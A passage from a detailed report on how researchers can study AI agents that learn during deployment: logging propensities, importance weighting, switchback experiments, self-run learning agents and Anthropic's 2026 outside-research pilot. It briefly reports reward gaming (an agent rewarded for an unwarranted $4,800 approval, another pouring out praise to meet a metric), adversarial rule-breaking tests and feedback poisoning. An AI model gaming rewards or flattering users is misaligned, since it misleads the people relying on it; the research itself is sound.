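A is better by ten points in each week, yet the pooled figures favour B, because the agent used A mainly when the requests were hard. To score a policy that always chooses A, set its probability of choosing A to 1. A success with A then counts 1/0.2 = 5 in the first week and 1/0.8 = 1.25 in the second. For B the two weights change places:

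A: (120 × 5 + 320 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 0.5

B: (400 × 1.25 + 60 × 5) / 2,000 = 0.4

The weighted figures restore A's ten-point lead. Weighting can also show whether the update helped, which matters more for a learning agent. Reweighting the second week's records to the old preference for B gives A a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, for an overall success rate of (320 × 0.25 + 60 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.32. The old version would have succeeded with only 32% of the second week's requests, and the updated agent succeeded with 38%, so the update raised the rate by six points. The agent's overall rate still fell from 52% to 38% because the second week's requests were harder.

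In this example, an analyst who knew each record's week could work out the propensities by counting. Real systems vary the probability from one request to the next, often based on information that outsiders never see, so counting does not recover it. Even with the propensities, an analyst without dates could not tell the effect of the update from that of the harder requests. Logs of a learning system therefore need both propensities and version or time stamps.

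Even with good records, the estimates can be rough. Saito and colleagues used 300,000 records from Thompson sampling to predict the click rate of the random policy in the campaign covering all items. The typical error of inverse propensity scoring was about 14% of the true rate, and with 10,000 records it was over 50%. A method that combines the weights with a model of which items people click, and shrinks the largest weights, reduced the error on the larger sample to about 9%. But on the smaller samples for men's and women's clothes, the click model alone did best. An outsider with only one policy's records cannot run this comparison, so they cannot be sure which method to trust.

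### The minimum fields for causal study

The two releases suggest a few things that a log must contain for researchers to estimate the effect of an agent's choices.

| Field | Yahoo's news logs | ZOZO's dataset | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context the system used | Visitor features such as age and gender | Scrambled visitor features and past clicks | Mistaking differences between visitors for effects of the item |
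| Options available | A pool of about 20 articles | 80, 46 or 34 items, depending on the campaign | Treating an unavailable item as a rejected one |
| Action and outcome | Article shown, click or no click | Item and position, click or no click | Crediting a result to the wrong choice |
| Propensity | The same for every article in the pool | A separate value for each choice | Favouring whatever the system happened to prefer in easy conditions |
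| Version and time | Timestamp, with one random rule throughout | Timestamp, with separate data and code for each policy | Pooling records from before and after a change |

Yahoo's unlogged business rules are a reason for agent logs to also record when a person or a fixed safety rule replaces the agent's choice. After such an override, the agent's own probability no longer describes how the action was chosen. For an agent with memory, researchers also need the memory state and longitudinal data.

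Most of these fields are easy to store at the time and hard or impossible to rebuild later. Propensity is an exception when the agent always takes the action it rates highest. The propensity is then always 1, and the log contains no alternatives for comparison, however many fields it has.

### Long traces and exploding weights

A click follows one choice, whereas the result of an agent's task may follow hundreds. A language model chooses its output token by token, and the probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight for a trace is therefore a product too:

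w = Π π_new(token | everything before it) / π_old(token | everything before it)

If the new version is 5% more likely to choose each of the 200 tokens in a trace, the trace's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely to choose each one, the weight is about 0.00004. The average then depends almost entirely on a few traces.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested propensity weighting in four test environments for agents, including a simulated web shop. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They used several standard methods to rank agents from another agent's records, then measured how well each ranking correlated with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal. Plain propensity weighting averaged −0.61, worse than guessing, even though the researchers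 had supplied the old model's token probabilities. Outsiders seldom have these probabilities, since commercial models run behind closed interfaces and companies delete old checkpoints.

Developers face the same problem when they train on records from a slightly older version of their model, and most remedies from 2025 and 2026 come from work on that case. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) adjusts the weight for length by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which reduces the 17,000 above to 1.05. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this is no longer the exact correction and so introduces a bias. It proposes weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to that point, and finds this unbiased and less variable than the full product. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) also starts from the running product, but controls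 its variance and limits extreme weights according to the length of the trace. For agents that work over several turns, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) calculates weights by turn.

These methods suit training better than measurement. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), correcting each token separately is numerically safer than correcting whole traces, but it optimizes a different objective. A developer can accept this if each update still improves the model and fresh data arrive soon. A researcher comparing the harmfulness of two checkpoints may get a stable estimate of a slightly different quantity from the one they need.

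Liu and colleagues train a second model on old traces to predict what the environment would return after each action, then run the new agent inside that simulation. This avoids the weights and does not require the old agent's probabilities, which makes the method attractive to outsiders. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true order across six comparisons, but the evidence is thin. Five of the comparisons covered only five agents each, mostly one agent with different amounts of random behaviour mixed in, and one confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The method is also designed to rank agents, not to estimate their success rates, so it could support a claim that one version does better than another but not a claim about how often either fails.

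### Users whom the agent has changed

Simple inverse propensity scoring treats each request as independent of what the system did before. Behdin and colleagues give the counterexample of a recommender that changes what its users like by repeatedly suggesting one kind of content. Such an agent can never return to an earlier situation, because its past actions are part of every later one.

Li and colleagues at Yahoo faced a mild form of this problem. They suspected that people become less likely to click on an article the more often they see it. Visitors in the live group saw the leading article repeatedly, while those in the random bucket usually saw a new one each time. To make the groups comparable, the researchers counted consecutive views of the same article as a single visit.

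Logs from a language agent that people use for months cannot be corrected so simply. Users learn how to phrase requests, hand over harder work as their trust grows, or stop checking the results. If a new checkpoint succeeds more often than the last, part of the gain may come from what users learned while using the old version. Weighting individual requests cannot separate this effect from improvements in the checkpoint itself, even if every propensity is correct. Longitudinal data would show how each user's requests changed, but establishing the cause would require giving comparable users different versions.

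### Confidence intervals for adaptive data

A learning system also controls how much evidence it gathers about each action, based on earlier results. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the system tries it once, then repeats it once only if the first try succeeds. Half of the histories end after one failure, with an observed success rate of 0. A quarter contain two successes, for a rate of 1, and a quarter contain a success and a failure, for a rate of 0.5. The average observed rate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, below the true 0.5, because the system doesn't try the action again after an initial failure and so never corrects the low estimate.

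*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) explains that this bias distorts the usual confidence intervals and hypothesis tests. Removing the bias is not enough to repair them. Leiner, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands*, point out that the variance of an unbiased estimate can still depend on the path the data collection took. When it does, the estimates may not follow the bell curve that ordinary intervals require. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves that the ordinary method can hold for some actions and fail for others in the same experiment.

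Statisticians have several remedies. Leiner and colleagues scale their estimate by the variation that actually built up during data collection, and in a simulated pricing problem their intervals were valid where standard ones failed. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reviews estimators that reweight each record as the assignment probabilities change. It also covers confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the analyst looks at the data. This helps when a new checkpoint may appear on any day. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) constructs intervals for the average reward of the whole adaptive policy, which is closer to what a study of a learning agent would report than the success rate of one action. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes the system's draws more variable to permit valid inference, a change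 that only the company running the system can make.

Even a valid confidence interval may reveal little about the learning method. Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses its first visitor to choose, effectively at random, between an option that always succeeds and one that always fails, then keeps that choice forever. Its average success rate over many runs is 0.5, but every run scores 0 or 1, however long it lasts. A commercial agent has only one history, so its logs can show how it turned out after learning from its users, but not how differently it might have turned out with other users in its first week.

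### Lyft's switchback experiments

Lyft faced a version of these problems when it tested its system for matching drivers with riders. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that the system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time, s, will earn over the next few hours. In simplified form, it revises this value V(s) after each trip:

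V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the place and time at which the trip ends, d is the trip's duration, γ is the discount on later earnings, and α is the learning rate. A trip that takes a driver to a profitable district raises the value of its starting point and gets priority in the next round of matches. Lyft decided against using a deep neural network to estimate these values because it was not transparent enough for such a critical component.

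Lyft tested the new system by switching it on and off for everyone in a region at once. It did not use an ordinary A/B test, which would have given the system to half the riders, because all riders share the same drivers. If the new system spreads drivers better across a city, riders in the other half also wait less, and the comparison misses part of the benefit. In the simplified design that Azagirre and colleagues describe, the first week is divided into pairs of hours, and a random draw decides which hour of each pair uses the new system. The second week reverses the schedule, so each system runs once in every hour of the week. Each region follows its own schedule, and the analysts discard the data around each switch.

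The new system could only move drivers by giving them trips, so its effect built up slowly. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after it was switched on, and Lyft needed periods of more than four hours. A week has 168 one-hour periods but at most 42 of four hours, so the test had fewer comparisons and had to run longer. Lyft ran the test for a month across its service areas in 2021. The share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%.

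Researchers could not have obtained these results from Lyft's old logs, which record drivers where the old algorithm had sent them. Reweighting individual matches cannot show what a city looks like after the new algorithm has been moving drivers for three hours. A log can replace a new experiment only to the extent that it records an earlier one. The Yahoo and ZOZO logs are more useful because both companies experimented while collecting them, by showing some visitors random items.

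Switchbacks work best for effects that fade when the treatment stops. Notes that an agent saves while running a new version would remain after the switch back, unless the company kept a separate copy of the memory for each condition. Weight updates would mix what the agent learned under both conditions. Users also remember what they have learned for more than a few hours. To study slow effects, a company would have to assign whole teams or organisations to different versions for months and accept fewer comparisons.

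There is also a middle way between logs and full experiments. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, start from what they call audit blind spots, situations that a new agent often reaches and the old one rarely or never did. More logs from the old agent cannot fill a gap of the second kind. Their method compares how often the new agent would visit each combination of situation and action, d(s, a), with how often it occurs in the available data, q(s, a):

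Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a)

Ψ is 1 when the data perfectly match the new agent's activity. A combination that makes up 10% of that activity but only 0.1% of the data adds 0.1² / 0.001 = 10. The auditor has a limited number of trials and runs them where they reduce Ψ most, given which situations an agent can reach. In two simulated tasks and a driving study based on records from the self-driving car company Waymo, this method gave more accurate estimates than other ways of collecting the data.

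Besides the logs, the auditor needs to know the new agent's action probabilities and be able to run trials under the same conditions as the logs. For a commercial language agent, both require the company's cooperation. The agent also must not change during the trials, so for a product that is updated as often as Composer, the company would have to preserve the checkpoint under audit and keep it running.

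## Learning agents that researchers deploy themselves

A research group that runs its own learning agent can recruit consenting users, decide how the agent learns, and keep every request, result and update. It does not depend on a company to preserve checkpoints, disclose action probabilities or permit trials. Two systems published in 2026 update an agent's weights during use, but their developers tested them only with simulated users. Two field studies from the same year involved real people, but only the agent's memory or instructions changed.

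### How OpenClaw-RL learns from replies and results

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a personal agent while people use it. The researchers work at Princeton University, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. It sends requests to a model on the researchers' server and uses the same connection to send the server whatever happened after each answer.

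The training uses this "next state", which may be the user's reply or a tool's output. A second model, the judge, compares the next state with the agent's answer and extracts up to two signals.

- The score is +1 if the task moved on as expected, −1 if the user asked for a correction or a tool returned an error, and 0 if the result is unclear.
- The hint is a short note on what the agent should have done differently, such as opening a file before answering. The judge writes one only if the next state contains a useful correction.

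The score raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer, much as Cursor's reward does. The hint can change individual tokens. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how the model's token probabilities shift. At each position in the answer, it takes the four tokens that the model had rated most likely and gives each token v the value

A(v) = w(v) · clip(log π(v | request, hint) − log π(v | request), −1, 1)

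Both probabilities also depend on the answer up to that point. The factor w(v) is larger for tokens to which the model already gave a high probability, and the clip prevents any single hint from causing an extreme change. Training then makes tokens with positive values more likely, so the model learns to answer without the hint as it would have answered with it. The judge writes three hints, and the system uses the one whose most likely tokens overlap most with the model's own. The full objective is the sum of the score term and the hint term, weighted equally.

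The system starts a training step after every 16 samples, then loads the new weights and clears the samples. A research group that wants a complete history has to copy the samples before they are cleared, along with the scores, hints and checkpoint. Those copies would give the group a kind of evidence about its own agent that no outsider has about Cursor's coding agent. They could include the propensities, because training already computes the probability of each token the agent chose. The group could also train two copies of one checkpoint, leaving one user's feedback out of the second, to measure what that user had taught the agent.

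The judge makes systematic mistakes that such a history could expose. Under its instructions, it treats every request for a change as a sign that the previous answer failed, so a user who has a new idea lowers the score of a good answer. It also treats a tool result without errors as a success, so Microsoft's fictional travel agent could have received +1 for approving the $4,800 trip because the approval went through.

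### What the simulated users showed

Wang and colleagues had a language model play a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who used OpenClaw to solve, grade and comment on mathematics homework. The student disliked formatting that looked machine-written, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted a warm tone. None of these simulated users mentioned their preference in their first message. The researchers counted the agent as adapted once its first reply met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. The agent ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the whole system needed eight GPUs, the processors used to train and run such models.

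| Method | Average sessions, one agent shared by all three users | Average sessions, a separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates from scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Weight updates from scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Weight updates from hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly helped. The advantage of weight updates over stored memory is less certain, because it almost disappears when each user has a separate agent. In that setup, memory was faster for the student, taking 13.4 sessions with Mem0 compared with 19.2 with weight updates. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared agent learned faster because the three goals are related. Another reason may be that three users produce 16 samples sooner than one, so the shared agent gets more updates per session.

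The measures are also easy to satisfy. The teacher's preference counted as met if the comment contained phrases such as "well done!" In one example, the agent originally wrote only that the correct answer was 189 hours. After training, it wrote five short paragraphs of praise, each ending in an emoji. The simulated teacher always accepts such comments, though a real teacher might soon tire of them.

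Wang and colleagues name two unsolved problems in using the model with real people. Misleading or malicious feedback could poison the model, and a model trained on one person's conversations may store private information in its weights.

### Situations that happen only once

Many training methods have a model attempt the same task several times and reward the attempts that did better than average. Wang and colleagues did this with eight attempts per task in their coding and computer-use tests. An agent in real use gets one attempt. Once it has emailed a customer, nobody can find out how that customer would have answered a different email.

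Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) designed *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service") for this condition. Its developers work at companies, not universities. CLaaS stores each attempt in a replay buffer and reuses it for several updates. Because the model has changed since the attempt, CLaaS weights each reused example in the same way as inverse propensity scoring. Updates change only a small set of added weights, which the system loads into the running model.

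In the test, a model with 8 billion parameters had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had three tries in each of 100 scenarios and adapted to what had worked. The untrained model resisted in 27.2% of cases. Adding feedback from earlier attacks to its instructions did not help (24.1%), but the best method of updating its weights raised the figure to 75.2% on scenarios it had already trained on. On new scenarios, the model resisted in 61.2% of cases with that method, compared with 28.3% when feedback was added to its instructions.

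Reusing examples accounted for much of the gain. With the best method, the final success rate was 45.3% when each example stayed in the buffer for one update and 75.2% when it stayed for 50. With a simpler method, REINFORCE++, training collapsed when examples stayed for 50 updates. Fallah and colleagues found the right settings by running the experiment repeatedly, which is not possible in a real deployment. A group that deploys such an agent to users would have to choose the settings in advance, and a bad choice might ruin the agent.

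Simulations, however, have the advantage that researchers can repeat them. Fallah and colleagues ran each method nine times, with the scenarios in three different orders. The final rate varied by ±1.2 points for the best method and ±8.5 points for REINFORCE++. A commercial agent has only one history, so researchers cannot measure how much luck affected its results.

### Two agents in daily work

Alzahrani (2026), in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, studied an agent he used in his own work as a physician and researcher at King Abdulaziz University in Jeddah. It helped him write manuscripts, prepare his teaching and build software. The agent used models from commercial providers and changed over time through the files stored alongside them, which grew to 502 memory-related files and 57 files of reusable instructions.

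The study ran for 115 days, from 31 January to 25 May 2026, and the agent was active on at least 96 of them. After removing duplicates across logs, Alzahrani had 75,671 records, including 8,059 messages from the user, 23,710 from the agent, 18,596 tool results and 2,385 tool calls. The surviving logs start two days late, and they contain nearly eight tool results for every recorded call, so many calls evidently went unlogged or appear under another heading. Alzahrani also counted 889 failures, checks, corrections and new rules in the agent's memory. He found them by keyword and warns that nobody else has verified the coding.

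Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, gave an agent to people who had not designed it. Two doctoral students joined the security operations centre of a large university, where staff examine alerts about possible intrusions. During 14 months of fieldwork, the students built a companion agent that gathers evidence on an alert and drafts a report. It ran on a local machine, mostly using a 30-billion-parameter model, and could read the centre's systems but not change them. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets between 29 April and 31 July 2026.

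The companion learned through changes to its instructions. Analysts could rewrite the text that set the order of its checks and the layout of its reports, and the system kept every version. For each ticket, the system also stored the conversation, tool calls, raw results, model and times. The researchers could then compare each draft with the report that the analyst signed.

Drafts written under an analyst's own instructions had a median similarity of 98.2% to the signed report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. A report written from scratch still scored about 50%. The instructions do not account for the whole difference, because analysts chose which tickets to give the companion and the researchers improved the companion in other ways during the same months.

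The paired records also showed why people overruled the agent. Of 40 alerts that the companion marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these were of one type, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. The analysts knew this, but the companion could not have learned it from any of its tools.

### Histories that stay with their owners

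Neither group published its full records. Although Alzahrani was the only user, his raw conversations contained passwords and other credentials, private project logs and unpublished material from collaborators, so he withheld them. He planned to release a de-identified list of events and the scripts that process it.

Banstola and colleagues could release even less. A non-disclosure agreement with the centre prevents them from sharing transcripts, tool results, screenshots and tickets. Ethics-board rules also protect some of the material, including the field notes. Outsiders receive the definitions of the researchers' coding categories and a count for each, which is aggregate access. Although these researchers owned the deployment, they face the problem that companies cite when they refuse access, because users' privacy and an institution's security need protection whoever runs the agent.

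Publishing the agent instead of its records would not solve this, because a copy of an agent reveals more about the place where it works as the agent adapts to that place. Banstola and colleagues also withheld the source code and instructions, because these show which evidence the centre checks and when it stops looking, and so where an intruder could hide. They concluded that a version without these details would no longer resemble the system they had studied. If weights can store a user's private information, as Wang and colleagues warn, publishing them could expose it.

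Controlled visits might help test the published counts without moving any data. An independent researcher could sign the same agreement and recode a sample of tickets inside the centre. Even a small check would be very useful for Alzahrani's study, in which one person was the user, designer and analyst.

### Consent and ethics review

Running the agent also makes researchers responsible for what it does to people. The university's ethics board approved Banstola and colleagues' study before the fieldwork began. Staff gave verbal consent, use of the companion was voluntary, and managers could not see its logs, which show how individual employees work. But the tickets also contained information about people outside the staff whose devices had set off the alerts. Alzahrani's paper does not mention an ethics review.

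*CHOIR* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem of hierarchy in four university laboratories, where 21 people used a chatbot with a shared, growing document memory for a month. Students usually asked questions in private, partly because they feared looking ignorant, so the laboratory directors, who maintained the documents, could not see what was missing from them. Making the questions more visible would have improved the agent's memory but exposed students to the embarrassment they feared.

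Weight updates make consent harder still, because a participant who corrects a shared agent also changes it for everyone else. Users in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) knew that their instructions and feedback would train later versions. Participants should be told at least that much. If someone withdraws, researchers can delete their records, but to remove their influence on the weights, researchers would have to return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without that person's data.

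Because the agent keeps learning, an ethics board also cannot examine in advance the version that participants will meet in the tenth week. The board can instead review the learning rule, the limits on what may change and the conditions for stopping. Clinical research offers a model. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes an algorithm that learned during a registered trial with people at risk of dental disease. Trella, Nahum-Shani and Yan (2024) say in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that such an algorithm must safeguard participants and leave data that scientists can still use. They propose planning for failures before the trial and monitoring the algorithm in real time.

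### How many users a question needs

The main weakness of this approach is that it produces little data. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), which retrained a model over long deployments with people, used a task that did not require large amounts of data, because a research group could not otherwise have run the study. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020) points out that budgets limit how much data researchers can buy from paid workers, and describes a free game whose players talked to the models for fun. Payment also changes behaviour. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) notes that people who use a system by choice may not bother to give detailed feedback, and that hostile feedback is a greater danger in public use.

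Costs also rise with each user. Alzahrani spent about $1,961 on his agent in less than four months, a figure he had not fully checked against invoices. Running the agent for a hundred people who used it as heavily would cost almost $200,000 over the same period, not counting any weight updates.

A few dozen users are enough to answer questions about mechanism, such as which correction changed a behaviour, whether an update erased an older skill, how much false feedback it takes to corrupt an agent, and whether success rose because the agent improved or because its users learned to ask better questions. Researchers can rarely answer these questions from commercial logs, because doing so requires controlled updates and copies of the agent that learn from different people. The answers come from small models, though, so they may not hold for large ones. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that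 forgetting gets worse as models grow.

Detecting small effects takes far more data. Suppose half of an agent's edits normally stay in the code. A test would then need about 30,000 edits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as Cursor's 2.28%, and more if many of the edits came from the same users. Rare failures are even harder to measure. Banstola and colleagues found one invented piece of evidence in 108 tickets. Even if those tickets had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 5%. Researchers would need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in a million tasks.

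Some questions are about large populations of users, such as whether an agent trained mostly on one group serves others worse, or how far a few thousand coordinated users could shift it. When three users share an agent, each supplies roughly a third of the feedback, so their influence on one another is weak evidence about a product with millions of users. Donated records can show how some people use a commercial agent, but only its operator can link their feedback to the updates that followed.

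## Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three outside research groups

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups research its users' conversations with Claude. Two were university laboratories, at Stanford and Oxford, and the third was METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group chose its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic used its software to answer them. The researchers had aggregate access, meaning they received counts and short descriptions but no conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes that no outsiders had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

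### From a question to a count

The software, Anthropic Insights, was formerly called Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way to find patterns in millions of conversations without anyone reading them. A study has six steps.

1. A researcher writes a set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. They can be multiple-choice, ask for a rating or be open-ended.
2. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the questions about it. Ordinary code handles simple ones, such as how many messages the user sent.
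3. The software tallies the multiple-choice answers and ratings. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers into clusters. Claude writes a name and description for each cluster.
4. The software merges or drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster's name and description, and alter or remove some.
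6. The researcher receives the remaining descriptions and counts.

One of Stanford's questions concerned high-stakes work. Claude first decided whether a mistake in the user's task would have severe consequences, and it answered yes for 19,447 of 249,834 conversations. For each of these, it completed a sentence that began "The high-stakes task the user is working on is to". The software sorted the completed sentences into 61 clusters within 11 larger groups. Stanford received each cluster's size and description, and tables showing how the conversations in that cluster scored on the other questions.

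### How the pilot ran

Anthropic began working with the groups in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company chose them because they had expertise it lacked and because it already knew and trusted them. Their agreements limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups were otherwise free to publish, even findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

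The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI models. They then revised the wording, Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed it, and Anthropic ran the questions on conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied conversations on the Claude.ai website. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and its sample came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. All three samples came from the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers and those who connect their own software to Claude through its API, so the pilot did not cover most use by businesses.

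Each group then had about 60 days to analyse its results and share a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described Insights.

Anthropic had also altered or removed some open-ended clusters before handing over the results.

| Study | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
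| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The affected clusters were larger than average in all three studies, and more than twice the average size in Stanford's. Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Losses of this size are very unlikely to overturn a finding that covers half of all conversations, but they would badly damage a study of how people evade safeguards. Oxford's figures also exclude one question whose results Anthropic removed completely.

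### What Stanford found

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May. They had Claude place each task in one of four tiers, based on how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much harm a mistake could do. Claude rated 20% of tasks as ephemeral, 24% as operational, 44% as consequential and 12% as high-stakes. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of tasks were high-stakes.

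The top two tiers add up to 56%, but this figure excludes the 34% of conversations that contained no task to rate, so about 37% of all conversations involved consequential or high-stakes work. The separate count of high-stakes conversations supports this reading, since 19,447 is 7.8% of the sample, or about 12% of the conversations with a task. Anthropic left out this qualification in its announcement and wrote that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. Similarly, the finding that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations covers only the 175,000 in which Claude judged that the user was trying to learn. The conversations in which it taught something make up about 47% of the whole sample.

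People led the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18.2%, though the share was 58.7% for slide decks and 4.9% for personal medical guidance. Conversations grew longer as the stakes rose, from an average of 6.5 turns for ephemeral tasks to 12.4 for high-stakes ones. Users substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations but in 52% of high-stakes ones, where more of them asked for explanations instead. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most.

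Something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of conversations. Claude caused the slowdown in 38.6% of these cases, the user in 19.4%, and both in the remaining 42.0%, typically because Claude misunderstood a vague request. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of cases. Those who challenged Claude's reasoning reached a productive outcome most often, 81.5% of the time. These figures cannot include problems that surfaced after the conversation ended, such as bad advice that the user followed. They also leave out people who gave up and started again in a new chat.

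A comparison of 19 countries provides weaker evidence. In countries whose governments scored higher on an index of readiness for AI, users more often sought to understand Claude's answers (a correlation of 0.54, p = 0.018) and less often used them directly (−0.46, p = 0.049). The researchers tested three such relationships. A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, and neither result meets it.

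### Preliminary results from Oxford and METR

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's announcement still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished. It summarised some early results from both groups but gave no effect sizes.

Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Anthropic reports that users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, engaged more intellectually when it was eccentric, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. The relationships among states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

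None of this establishes that Claude's behaviour changed how people felt, because a cheerful user may also draw warmer answers. Claude also made both judgments from the same text. If a friendly reply leads Claude to rate the user as happier, the two ratings will rise together even when the user's mood has not changed. Ratings from users themselves would help distinguish real changes in mood from this effect.

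METR is estimating how much time coding agents save and whether newer models save more. It had already tried a version of this with transcripts from its own staff. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), the measure, which follows earlier work by Anthropic, is

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

For the pilot, Claude guessed how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared these guesses with the time people took using different Claude models, and its preliminary finding is that newer models deliver a significant speedup over older ones. METR also found that Claude's guesses correlated with known completion times from a previous study of developers.

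A correlation does not show that Claude's estimates are the right size. If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same, but a true factor of 1.5 would appear as 3. The comparison between models is safer because the error cancels out if it is proportionally the same for both. With the same doubling, true factors of 1.5 and 2 would appear as 3 and 4, and the newer model's advantage would still be a third. The error would no longer cancel out if people gave the newer model harder or longer tasks and Claude misjudged those tasks more.

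Anthropic notes that METR's proposal resembled the company's own study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The overlap will let readers compare METR's conclusions with Anthropic's.

### Labels that nobody can check

These findings depend on Claude having interpreted the conversations correctly. Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten WildChat conversations, which they also labelled by hand. At first, Claude's answers matched their labels 56% of the time. They reworded the questions until the answers matched on every conversation in the sample, but wording fitted to ten conversations may fail on others. Even if Claude answered correctly on ten new conversations, a true accuracy as low as 74% would still be statistically plausible.

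They also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see how widely the answers spread across the available categories. If pₖ is the share of conversations in category k and there are K categories, the measure is

H_norm = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

The score is 0 if every conversation falls into one category and 1 if all categories are equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. A low score identifies a question that puts almost every conversation in one category, but the score doesn't measure accuracy, because random answers would score close to 1.

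Nobody could repeat the hand check on the Claude data. WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude does, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic's own teams fix this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

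Anthropic removed all results for one of Oxford's questions because it "strongly suspected" that a misphrased prompt had led to misleading descriptions. Its staff do not read the underlying conversations when they use Insights for research, so they could not confirm this directly. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deleted descriptions were wrong, but an independent reader with access to a few dozen of the conversations could probably have found out.

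Anthropic's guidance to the groups describes several other ways that labels can be wrong. If researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. In an invented example, Claude has to judge each user's attitude to running and concludes that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting still. The instructions for naming clusters also favour clear descriptions of harm, so agreement with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation can belong to only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is, and open-ended clusters to learn what it consists of.

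In tests of the original system, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. The tests covered only conversation topics. Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the tests to support labels for Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are the subject of Oxford's study and part of Stanford's work on friction.

Labelling errors do the most damage when a behaviour is rare. The rate that Insights reports is

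reported rate = true rate × share of cases caught + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

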